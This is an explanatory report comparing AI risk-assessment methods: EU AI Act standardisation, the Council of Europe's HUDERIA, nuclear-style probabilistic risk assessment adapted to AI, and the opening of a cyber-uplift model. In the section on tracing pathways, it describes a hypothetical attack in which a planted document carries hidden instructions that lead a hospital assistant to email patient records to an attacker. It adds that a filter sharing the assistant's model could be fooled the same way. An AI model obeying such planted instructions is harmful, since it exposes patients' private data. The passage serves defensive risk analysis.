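In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Novelli, Casolari and colleagues propose a way to combine risk estimates with a proportionality test. They argue that the AI Act sorts systems too broadly by field of use, and want assessors to study concrete scenarios instead. Their method adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research.

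In that framework, risk has four determinants. For a flood, the hazard is the rising water, exposure is the number of homes in its path, vulnerability is how easily those homes and their residents are harmed, and response is what people do about it, such as building a dyke. Each determinant has its own drivers, and the determinants affect one another. A dyke reduces flooding but may encourage people to build behind it, which increases exposure.

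Applied to the triage system, the framework gives something like this:

- **Hazard:** the model misreads symptoms that patients describe in a second language.
- **Exposure:** 10,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients a year write in one.
- **Vulnerability:** some are in severe pain, and some have nobody with them who can explain.
- **Response:** a nurse reviews their cases, which shortens their wait but may lengthen everyone else's.

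The hospital learns more from this than from a single "medium" rating, because it can see which part to change. It might not be able to improve the model, but it could hire interpreters to reduce vulnerability.

Assessors next apply a proportionality test. They first ask whether the system serves a legitimate aim, such as reaching emergencies sooner, and whether it achieves that aim. They then ask whether something less harmful would work about as well. If the hospital could send second-language patients straight to a nurse without delaying emergencies, the longer wait is unnecessary and fails the test. Assessors can reach that conclusion without deciding how many minutes of unequal waiting equal one heart attack. Comparing alternatives can therefore settle many cases without a common scale for different harms.

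Only if no such alternative exists do the assessors have to balance the interference against the benefit. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a well-known formula for this. Light, moderate and serious effects score 1, 2 and 4. Evidence counts fully if it is certain, by half if it is plausible and by a quarter if it is merely not evidently false. When the two rights matter equally in the abstract, the formula reduces to:

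weight = (interference × reliability of its evidence) ÷ (benefit × reliability of its evidence)

A result above 1 means that the interference is unjustified. Here are three invented assessors who look at the same triage system and are all certain about the longer wait:

| | Interference | Benefit | Evidence for the benefit | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Moderate (2) | Serious (4) | Certain (1) | 0.5 | Justified |
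| Assessor B | Serious (4) | Serious (4) | Certain (1) | 1 | Tie |
| Assessor C | Serious (4) | Serious (4) | Plausible (½) | 2 | Unjustified |

Changing one grade by one step is enough to turn a justified interference into a tie, and a second such change makes it unjustified. The arithmetic makes the assessors' disagreements easy to find. A and B differ about how bad the wait is, and B and C differ about the evidence. More data might resolve the disagreement between B and C, but A and B could share all their data and still disagree. Expressing these judgments as numbers does not make them comparable in the way two temperature measurements are.

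### The delays

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission first asked for standards in 2023. Work on prEN 18228 began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's project page, *AI Risk Management*. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for sending the draft to public enquiry, when national standards bodies vote and anyone can comment through them. The enquiry started on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late.

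In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced measures to speed up the work. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and AI Act standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version, after publication. The standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw in its treatment of rights, even if a commenter had found it.

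The committee finished its draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Finland took comments from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to its standards association, SFS (2026). The enquiry on the German-language version ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. No overall result was public by early December 2026.

Judging by the related standard EN 18286, on quality management, a bad result for prEN 18228 would probably delay the draft by months but not end it. EN 18286 failed its enquiry in January 2026. ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted vote, and that it drew 1,288 comments. After revisions, CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, as they announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It came into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's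 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Meanwhile, lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking them to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. An amendment in 2026 moved the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, although the duty to tell customers about chatbots still applied from August 2026.

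The catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date for prEN 18228. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet that date, the Commission still has to assess and cite the standard. If that took four months, the time between the approval of EN 18286 and its entry into force, triage suppliers would have about four months to apply the finished text before their duties began.

### Who wrote the draft

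The draft defines acceptable risk in terms of "the current values of society", so it matters who represents society on the committee. EU law gives a formal role to four organisations. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228. ETUC, which represents workers, leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC co-chairs that task group and has experts in every working group. The environmental body ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions. Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

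Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the process. It asked for the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, and for meeting minutes. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a survey. It added that standards need industry's technical knowledge.

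The survey doesn't settle the dispute. It received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not be fully representative. A count of participants also doesn't show who had time to draft clauses and attend meetings. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is a part. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process make it hard for such groups to take part. Outsiders can't check the balance because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

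The Commission rejected the idea of applying its rules for expert groups because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts, but not to requiring disclosure, since experts could name their employers and keep working. On disclosure, the Commission replied that someone would first have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public's right to read harmonised standards begins only after they are cited in the Official Journal. The main choices about rights are made before then.

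In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to meet the Commission to find out whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and two days later publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). By then the German enquiry on prEN 18228 had been closed for more than two weeks.

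## The Council of Europe's human rights method

The draft standard prEN 18228 is for companies that supply AI systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has a method that public bodies can also use when they buy or run an AI system. The method is called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment), and its current text is the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). ISO 31000 starts from an organisation's objectives, whereas HUDERIA starts from people's rights. It also covers damage to elections, courts and other public institutions.

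### A voluntary method beside a binding treaty

The Council also drew up a treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention. Countries that join it must meet a baseline for managing AI's risks and impacts. Signatories include the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, according to LexBlog. At a committee meeting in 2026, a speaker was still urging countries to ratify the treaty so that it could enter into force (Council of Europe, 2026).

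Countries can use HUDERIA for this work, adapt it or choose something else. The Council of Europe's news item *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) describes HUDERIA as supporting the treaty's implementation, but HUDERIA's adopted text states that it is "not a means for implementing" the treaty and has no legal effect.

Earlier versions were more ambitious. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), which included a "Risk Index Number". In a later confidential draft, the CAI Secretariat, the staff of the Council's AI committee, promised "a uniform approach" to assessing risks and proposed putting the method in an annex to the treaty, where it would be easier to revise. That draft already let countries choose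 their own formula for combining risk factors but required "some form of stakeholder engagement" for systems in sensitive areas.

The adopted text makes engagement optional and lets users reorder the steps or skip some. Agencies in two countries could therefore both report using HUDERIA without having followed the same process.

### Context-based risk analysis

Suppose a public agency receives 100,000 disability benefit claims a year. It wants to buy an AI assistant that reads each claim form and the medical letters, then recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker makes the final decision.

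The agency starts with context-based risk analysis (COBRA), in which it describes the system and the people the system will affect, then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. To help find them, the Council offers 34 questions about the setting the system will work in, how its developers built it and how staff will use it. The agency then identifies the rights at stake using a list of 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, non-discrimination and social protection.

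The engineer finds that the training data include few people whose conditions fluctuate, such as those with multiple sclerosis, who may be able to walk one day and not the next. The lawyer finds that the supplier trained the assistant on the agency's past decisions, including many that tribunals later overturned. One of the 34 questions is also about the danger of "illusory" human oversight. Oversight could be illusory here if caseworkers who handle 40 claims a day accept whatever the assistant recommends.

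COBRA ends with triage, in which the agency decides whether to go ahead and how much more assessment to do. It considers "zero questions", such as whether an existing method would solve the problem better and whether the data are good enough. If hiring more caseworkers would shorten the queue with less risk, for example, the agency can drop the project. The agency also considers whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, so the dispute over weighing rights comes up here too.

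The agency can also end the assessment at triage if it finds the impacts insignificant or unlikely. Engagement normally comes later, so the agency could do this before any claimant has had a say.

### What a claimant can add

Engagement with affected people has five parts. The agency works out who they are, considers its own team's blind spots, sets aims, picks a method and carries it out. In this case, the team realises that none of its members has claimed disability benefit, so it pays a charity to interview 30 claimants.

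One claimant, who has multiple sclerosis, points out that the form allows only a yes or no answer to "Can you walk 50 metres?" On a good day the true answer is yes. The assistant therefore starts from a misleading answer, which better training data would not fix. The engineer and the lawyer had both studied the training data, but neither had filled in the form as a claimant.

### Four factors and no formula

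The third step is the risk and impact assessment. The team works out how each harm could come about and then considers four factors:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far they can get back to their earlier situation, and with how much effort.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

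Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity.

In the engineer's tests, the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 6% of the 10,000 claimants with fluctuating conditions and for 1% of the other 90,000. Caseworkers catch half of these errors. That leaves 300 wrongful refusals a year in the first group and 450 in the second, so people with fluctuating conditions make up 10% of claimants but suffer 40% of the wrongful refusals. Here is how three people might judge the 300:

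| Factor | Engineer | Lawyer | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A wrong entry in a file | Loss of a legal entitlement, and possible discrimination | No money for rent |
| Scope | 300 people a year | All 10,000, since they all face the higher error rate | 300 households, plus people who give up on claiming |
| Reversibility | Easy: correct the file and pay the arrears | Possible, through an appeal that takes six months | Impossible after an eviction |
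| Probability | 3% per claim | Almost certain to happen to somebody | Higher for people too ill to chase missing evidence |

All three can be right about the facts. They disagree partly because they are describing different things. The engineer is thinking of the agency's records, while the claimant is thinking of a home. HUDERIA gives some support to the claimant's answer on reversibility, because assessors using it are meant to consider that some groups need more effort than others to recover from the same harm.

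The team still has to combine the four factors, and HUDERIA leaves the method to the user, mentioning calculations, risk matrices and written rules as options. Suppose the team grades each factor from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst, and gives 4 for scale, 2 for scope, 3 for reversibility and 2 for probability. The average is 2.75, so if the team uses averages and "high" starts at 3, the risk is medium. A second agency could give the same grades but rate the risk high, because its rules treat any risk with a 4 for scale as high.

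HUDERIA allows both approaches. It suggests that assessors may consider grave harms that affect few people, which is a reason to prefer the second agency's rule, but it doesn't require them to.

The grades have no fixed meaning either. The closest thing to a common scale is a set of examples for scope, where a system that sorts 10,000 job applicants a year is "moderate" and one that covers 1.2 million health insurance customers is "large". The agency's 100,000 claimants fall between the two.

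### Mitigation, remedy and review

HUDERIA ranks the possible responses from most to least preferred. For the benefits assistant, they might look like this:

1. **Avoid:** the assistant may recommend approval but never refusal, and staff assess the remaining claims from scratch.
2. **Mitigate:** the agency rewrites the question about walking and sends claims that mention fluctuating conditions to experienced caseworkers.
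3. **Restore:** it reinstates the benefit after a wrongful refusal and pays the arrears.
4. **Compensate:** it pays for losses it can't undo, such as the cost of an eviction.

The plan also names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, tells claimants how to seek a remedy. The lawyer wants every refusal letter to explain what the assistant recommended and why, so the claimant has something to appeal against. The engineer warns that the assistant's stated reasons may not match how it reached its recommendation. The claimant wants a phone number that somebody answers and payments that continue during the appeal. HUDERIA encourages the agency to give people information they can use in proceedings, but the legal remedies depend on national and international law.

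Finally, the agency repeats the assessment as things change, for example if the supplier updates the model or parliament changes who qualifies for the benefit. HUDERIA sets no interval or trigger for these reviews, so the agency must choose its own. An overdue review is easier to spot if the plan gives an interval and a measurable trigger, such as "every six months, or sooner if successful appeals rise by a fifth".

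### Pilots and published evaluations

In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) piloted HUDERIA on a Korean tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The tool breaks a risk score into the contributions of particular genes, so a doctor can tell a patient why the score is high. The team of 16 included specialists in medicine, law, ethics, human rights and computer science. They combined HUDERIA with Z-Inspection, an existing method in which experts from different fields discuss a system together, and compared the two.

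The pilot shows that a mixed team can apply HUDERIA to a real tool at the design stage. It is weaker evidence that the method works well, because several authors belong to the school that built the tool and one is a Council of Europe official. A town council would also struggle to assemble 16 specialists. A second team would have to assess the same tool separately to test whether HUDERIA gives consistent results.

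Less information is available on other pilots and national use. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, a company blog post, mentions pilots that were expected to inform an updated version in early 2026. The Council launched a training academy and a practitioners' forum in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). At the forum's second meeting, in February 2026, participants discussed the usability of the COBRA questions and plans for an online tool. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars them from revealing who said what, so the discussion gives outsiders limited evidence.

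With an online tool, busy agencies might be tempted to let a language model do the assessment. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports a small pilot in which leading models regularly did poorly at spotting which human rights issues a situation raised. The paper also notes that HUDERIA offers no empirical basis for judging whether a model can reason about rights. An agency that relied on a model's draft might refine the answers about privacy without noticing that the draft omitted discrimination.

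### HH4AI's gates

HUDERIA leaves so much open that some organisations will want a more fixed procedure. Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *HH4AI*, offer one, designed at the University of Milan and the consultancy Deloitte to help organisations comply with the EU AI Act. It has three phases, with a gate after each one that lets only the relevant issues through:

1. Staff describe the system, its field of use and its stage of development. These answers filter the questions for the next phase.
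2. Staff fill in a human rights checklist. Topics with a high relevance score go forward.
3. Staff examine specific scenarios for each remaining topic. They consider the effect on individuals and on society, how hard the harm would be to reverse and how long it would last, then rate the scenario "relevant", "partially relevant" or "irrelevant".

The output is a list of corrective actions, each with a named owner. Compared with HUDERIA, this gives organisations a more definite order of work and a common set of ratings. But "relevant" combines several judgments in one word, and the four things staff consider when they rate a scenario do not include probability.

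The gates save time, but an early mistake can remove a relevant question from the rest of the assessment. Ceravolo and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional medical triage chatbot that uses large language models. In the first phase they record that it doesn't rely on generative AI, although large language models are a form of generative AI, and so they drop the questions about it. An assessor who later noticed the chatbot inventing symptoms would have to reopen the gate.

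The assessors are also all insiders. In the benefits example, the agency's engineer and lawyer would probably answer the checklist competently and still miss the problem with the form. Ceravolo and colleagues plan to add outside participants and numerical measures.

### Whether participation is worth the cost

The Council of Europe says engagement can improve the information behind an assessment, build trust and make the system work better, but its text cites no studies to support this. Engagement could plausibly improve the information about the benefits assistant, because claimants know how the form misleads people and what happens to them while they wait for an appeal. They would probably add less on whether the supplier's servers are secure.

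As a rough estimate, suppose the 30 interviews cost €15,000 and each wrongful refusal costs the agency €500 in appeal work. The interviews pay for themselves if they prevent 30 wrongful refusals, a tenth of the yearly total among people with fluctuating conditions. This leaves out the much larger cost to the claimants. A small town with 200 claims a year could expect fewer than one such refusal annually, so savings on appeals alone would not cover the same interviews. It could use the larger agency's findings or work through a national charity.

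Participation can also become a formality. An agency might hold the interviews only after signing the contract, when changing the system would be expensive. Claimants may be reluctant to criticise the body that pays their benefits, and the most ill are the least likely to attend. HUDERIA warns about hard-to-reach groups and recommends sharing the findings, but leaves the whole process to the agency's discretion.

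*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that rights assessments should not become one-off compliance documents, and that affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work. The benefits agency could hold the interviews before it signs the contract, then publish each objection with its response, including those it rejected. A claimant could then check whether the question about walking had changed.

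Even sincere participation makes results harder to compare. Another agency could buy the same assistant, interview 30 different people and never hear about the form. A shared list of questions for claimants would reduce this variation. The Council planned to produce question lists and examples of engagement methods in 2026, but the edition it published that April did not include them.

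## Probabilistic risk assessment, from reactors to AI

Assessors who use HUDERIA have to judge how probable a harm is, but it doesn't include a way to calculate that probability. Estimating it is hardest for accidents that have never happened, because there are no past cases to count. US nuclear regulators had this problem with reactor meltdowns in the early 1970s and turned to probabilistic risk assessment. They broke an accident into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined these to estimate the probability of the accident. Their first big attempt had serious faults, but the nuclear industry still uses probabilistic risk assessment.

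### The Reactor Safety Study

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by researchers who model AI-enabled cyberattacks, recounts how US regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that meltdowns were possible but very unlikely. When the first full study of the risk began, one technical adviser wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

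The Atomic Energy Commission had begun the study by August 1972 to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the commission's regulatory staff commented on a draft and suggested explaining the methods and results better.

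The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the final version of the *Reactor Safety Study* that October. Engineers usually call the study by its report number, WASH-1400. According to the press release, a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

### Event trees and fault trees

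An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works or fails. Suppose a plant has a 0.01 probability per year of losing its outside electricity supply. The cooling pumps then need one of two backup generators, and each generator fails one time in ten.

| First generator | Second generator | Probability per year if they fail independently | Probability per year if they always fail together |
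|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Fails | Works | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

If the generators fail independently, the probability that the plant loses its pumps in a given year is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or about once in 10,000 years. If whatever stops one generator always stops the other, the second adds no protection and the probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times higher.

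A fault tree runs backward from a failure to its causes. Here the failure is a loss of all backup power, which happens only if the first generator *and* the second fail. Each generator fails if its fuel tank is empty (probability 0.02), *or* its starter motor is broken (0.05), *or* somebody left a valve closed (0.03), so each has about a one in ten chance of failing.

Suppose an engineer notices that both generators draw fuel from the same tank. An empty tank would stop both, so the chance of losing all backup power rises from about 0.01 to about 0.026, and the plant would lose its pumps about once in 3,800 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Some common causes are harder to find than a shared tank, which is easy to see on a drawing. For example, a technician might make the same mistake on both generators.

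### The Lewis review

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study's conclusions, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included university scientists, an official from the Environmental Protection Agency and a researcher from the electricity industry's institute.

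The group reported in September 1978, and the NRC's policy statement (1979) summarises its findings. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It attributed this to inadequate data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures.

The generator example shows how quickly errors build up. If each of its three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could lie anywhere between about 1 in 370 and 1 in 270,000 a year. This range does not account for a shared fuel tank.

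The reviewers also found that the text was so unclear that outsiders struggled to follow the reasoning, and that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticism. They were especially critical of the executive summary, which played down both the uncertainty and the consequences of an accident. Harold Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the report.

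Even so, the group said that fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, were the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities. The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. In the same statement, it told staff to keep using the parts of the study backed by good data and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation.

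The NRC told one correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. Many people heard only that it had accepted the report. *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast by The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described a government forced to rethink how safe nuclear power was.

### Why the method survived

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to accident risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the accident unfolded through such events.

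The NRC later set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. If losing the pumps damages the core, the plant in the example is right at the limit when its generators fail independently and ten times over it when they always fail together. Whether a plant is judged to meet the benchmark can therefore depend on an argument about a fuel tank.

The method was usable largely because people could reject one part of it and keep the rest. An engineer could dispute the failure rate of a single valve, and the NRC could reject the total risk estimate but keep the accident sequences. The post gives much of the credit to explicit assumptions, which reviewers could check. The Lewis group's complaints about clarity suggest that outsiders must also be able to follow how the assumptions lead to the answer.

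Nuclear engineers also had an advantage over AI assessors because they could all count the same outcome, a damaged core, and a single regulator could set the maximum acceptable frequency. That gave one industry a common process, scale and threshold without requiring anyone to compare a meltdown with a different kind of harm, such as discrimination.

### Sorting an AI system into aspects

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, try to adapt the method to general-purpose AI. They deliberately give up some precision to cover more kinds of harm, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

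Assessors of a neural network work through a taxonomy of "aspects" because it has no components like pumps and valves to list. Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections buys a general-purpose assistant that searches documents, answers staff questions and sends emails.

| Category | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do, such as reason or act without supervision | It adds new documents to its own collection |
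| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm, for instance in biology or computer security | It knows which drugs are dangerous together |
| Affordances | The tools, access and settings through which it acts | It can open patient records and send email |
| Impact domains | Where harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere | Patients' privacy |

The four categories divide into ten groups and then into about 60 aspects, with sample hazards under each. Assessors add hazards that fit the system they are studying.

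Assessors look at each aspect in several ways. In "bottleneck analysis" they hold everything else fixed and imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, such as an assistant that can email anyone in the world rather than only hospital staff. They also consider harm from incompetence, such as an assistant inventing a drug dose, and harm from competence, such as an assistant skilfully carrying out an attacker's instructions. They can also look at pairs of aspects. For example, access to records and access to email are each fairly safe alone, but together they make a leak possible.

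### From a document to a data leak

The next step is to trace how a hazard could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who plants a document in an AI system's collection. At the hospital, the six parts of their pathway might look like this:

1. **Source aspect:** the assistant takes in outside documents by itself.
2. **First hazard:** an attacker sends a document that contains hidden instructions.
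3. **Intermediate step:** the assistant adds it to the collection.
4. **Propagation:** a nurse asks an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the document and obeys it.
5. **Final hazard:** the assistant emails patient records to the attacker.
6. **Impact:** patients lose their privacy.

Assessors can follow the pathway forward, as in an event tree, or work back from the leak, as in a fault tree. Working backward might reveal a second route to the same leak, such as an old account that still has access to every record.

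Assessors can trace wider social effects with a list of 26 "propagation operators", which are named ways for harm to spread or grow. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic system does slightly worse for one group of patients. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same weakness, and doctors come to depend on them. The second-language patients' longer wait could spread in the same way from one hospital to a whole country, which a fault tree for a single hospital would miss. But according to the paper, estimates for such social steps usually rest on expert judgment, because data or a tested model is seldom available.

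### Bands for severity and likelihood

Assessors estimate a pathway's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance in a year that an attacker gets a document into the collection, a 0.3 chance that the assistant then obeys it, and a 0.1 chance that the email filter fails to stop the records. The pathway's probability for that year is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015.

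Wisakanto and colleagues don't want assessors to put much faith in the exact figure, so they place it in a band. Likelihood level 8 means at least a 1 in 10 chance, and each level down to level 1 is ten times less likely than the one above. Level 0 is for things that are practically impossible. Severity has six levels:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
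| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

A lookup table then combines the severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the hospital's leak would cost $30 million, it has severity 1 and likelihood 6, which gives a risk level of 3. If 20 hospitals share one document collection and all lose their records together, the cost is $600 million and the risk level is 4.

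A shared AI model can cause the same problem as the shared fuel tank. Suppose the email filter runs on the same model as the assistant, so that whatever fools one also fools the other. The filter then adds no protection, the probability is 0.015 and the single hospital's risk level rises from 3 to 4. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the probability of each step *given* the steps before it, which allows for shared causes, but somebody still has to notice that the filter and the assistant share a model.

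The severity table sets a common scale, which ISO, NIST and the Council of Europe all avoided doing. At its lowest level, one death ranks with $10 million of damage, 300 people out of work for a year, or the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest. People who agree on all the facts could reject any of these equivalences, which may be why the three bodies set no such scale. The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270) and rounding. The authors chose this steep progression because harm from AI can cascade through society, but they picked the Fibonacci pattern for convenience and did not base it on measurements of harm.

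The table has no row for rights. An assessor could list the second-language patients' wait as a harm to individuals, but could grade it only in money or as "social disruption." At a single hospital, the harm would probably fall below the lowest level.

The tables also appear to contain errors. The $40 billion at level 4 should probably be $400 billion, because at all other levels up to 5 a death corresponds to $10 million. As printed, a $100 billion loss is "devastating", but with the corrected figure it would only be "severe". In another row, 12 million lost jobs count as level 4 but 15,000 count as level 5. The everyday examples for likelihood put two poker hands in the wrong order, with four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) at a lower level than a straight flush (about 1 in 65,000). An event with odds of one in a billion has no level. These errors are easy to fix, but they matter because assessors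 are meant to calibrate their judgment against the tables.

### The log and the report card

For every scenario, assessors record the pathway, their assumptions and reasons, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. They also note which version of the system they studied and whether they had access to its inner workings. At the hospital, assessors might log the assumption that the filter and the assistant fail independently. A reviewer who knows that both run on the same model could then correct that assumption without redoing the whole assessment.

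When a team does the assessment, its members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons wherever the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree. The final figure is the highest estimate that still seems well justified after the discussion.

A spreadsheet workbook collects the results in a report card, which shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also sorts the scenarios into six kinds of social breakdown, such as failing infrastructure or a collapse in public health. Wisakanto and colleagues say that people should read the card alongside the full log and a table showing the number of scenarios at each level. This is sensible, given what happened to the executive summary of WASH-1400, but policymakers with little time may still read only the card.

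Reporting the maximum keeps an average from hiding a serious risk, but it makes assessments harder to compare. A team that writes 200 scenarios will probably find a higher maximum than a team that writes 20 about the same system. The framework has 11 protocols of different depth, and a code on each assessment shows which one the team used. This helps, but two teams following the same protocol can still think of different numbers of scenarios. The framework also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, although its authors hope that future standards will use its scale to set thresholds.

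### Whether anyone can list an AI system's failures

The main objection to applying this method to AI is that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical probabilistic risk assessment depends on such a list. Physics limits what a pump can do, but people use a general-purpose model in ways its developers never considered, and the model may find new ways around a safeguard. Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this objection and compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

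They reply that a useful assessment doesn't need a complete list. The taxonomy makes assessors look beyond the familiar dangers, and tracing backward from harms can reveal pathways they missed when tracing forward. Where there is no failure data, assessors can still give a rough band and record their reasons. The authors think this is better than unexamined intuition, and that waiting for proof of harm would mean neglecting serious risks. They concede that their method can't guarantee safety or deal fully with dangers nobody has imagined.

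This is a good argument for searching more systematically, but a weaker one for trusting the final score. The report card leaves out any scenario nobody thought of, so a low score could mean that the system is safe or that the team missed some risks. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggest that many current risk models may give only lower bounds on risk. Such estimates can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but they can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

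The contrast with reactors is smaller than the objection implies, because the Lewis group found that nobody could quantify common-cause failures in reactors either. The shortage of failure records for AI matters more, and it will be hard to fix while developers replace their models within months. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader called Fabien says that modelling contributed much more to risk assessments for reactors than it does to those for AI-enabled cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

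### No public assessment of a real model

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full application of the framework to a real AI model. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, lists an early version of the workbook, from November 2024, and the 2025 paper. In that paper, Wisakanto and colleagues said the workbook was in initial user testing and that they planned to publish case studies. Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, call the framework "robust and defensible" but cite no completed assessment.

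Outside experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework as it developed. They liked how it breaks down complex scenarios, records uncertainty and traces pathways in both directions, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Their comments led to changes, but don't show whether two teams would give the same AI system similar scores.

As with HUDERIA, two teams would have to assess the same system separately to find out. Comparing their logs would then show where they disagreed. The taxonomy would need work if they found different pathways, but if they found the same pathways and chose different bands, the problem would be in the scales or the evidence.

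## Numerical models of AI-enabled cyber harm

Wisakanto and colleagues place each risk in a broad band. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI want a figure in dollars per year, and they have started with cyberattacks, which leave some records of past losses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without AI, and call the difference "uplift".

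### The six steps

Suppose assessors want to know how much AI would help criminals who lock hospitals' files and demand a ransom.

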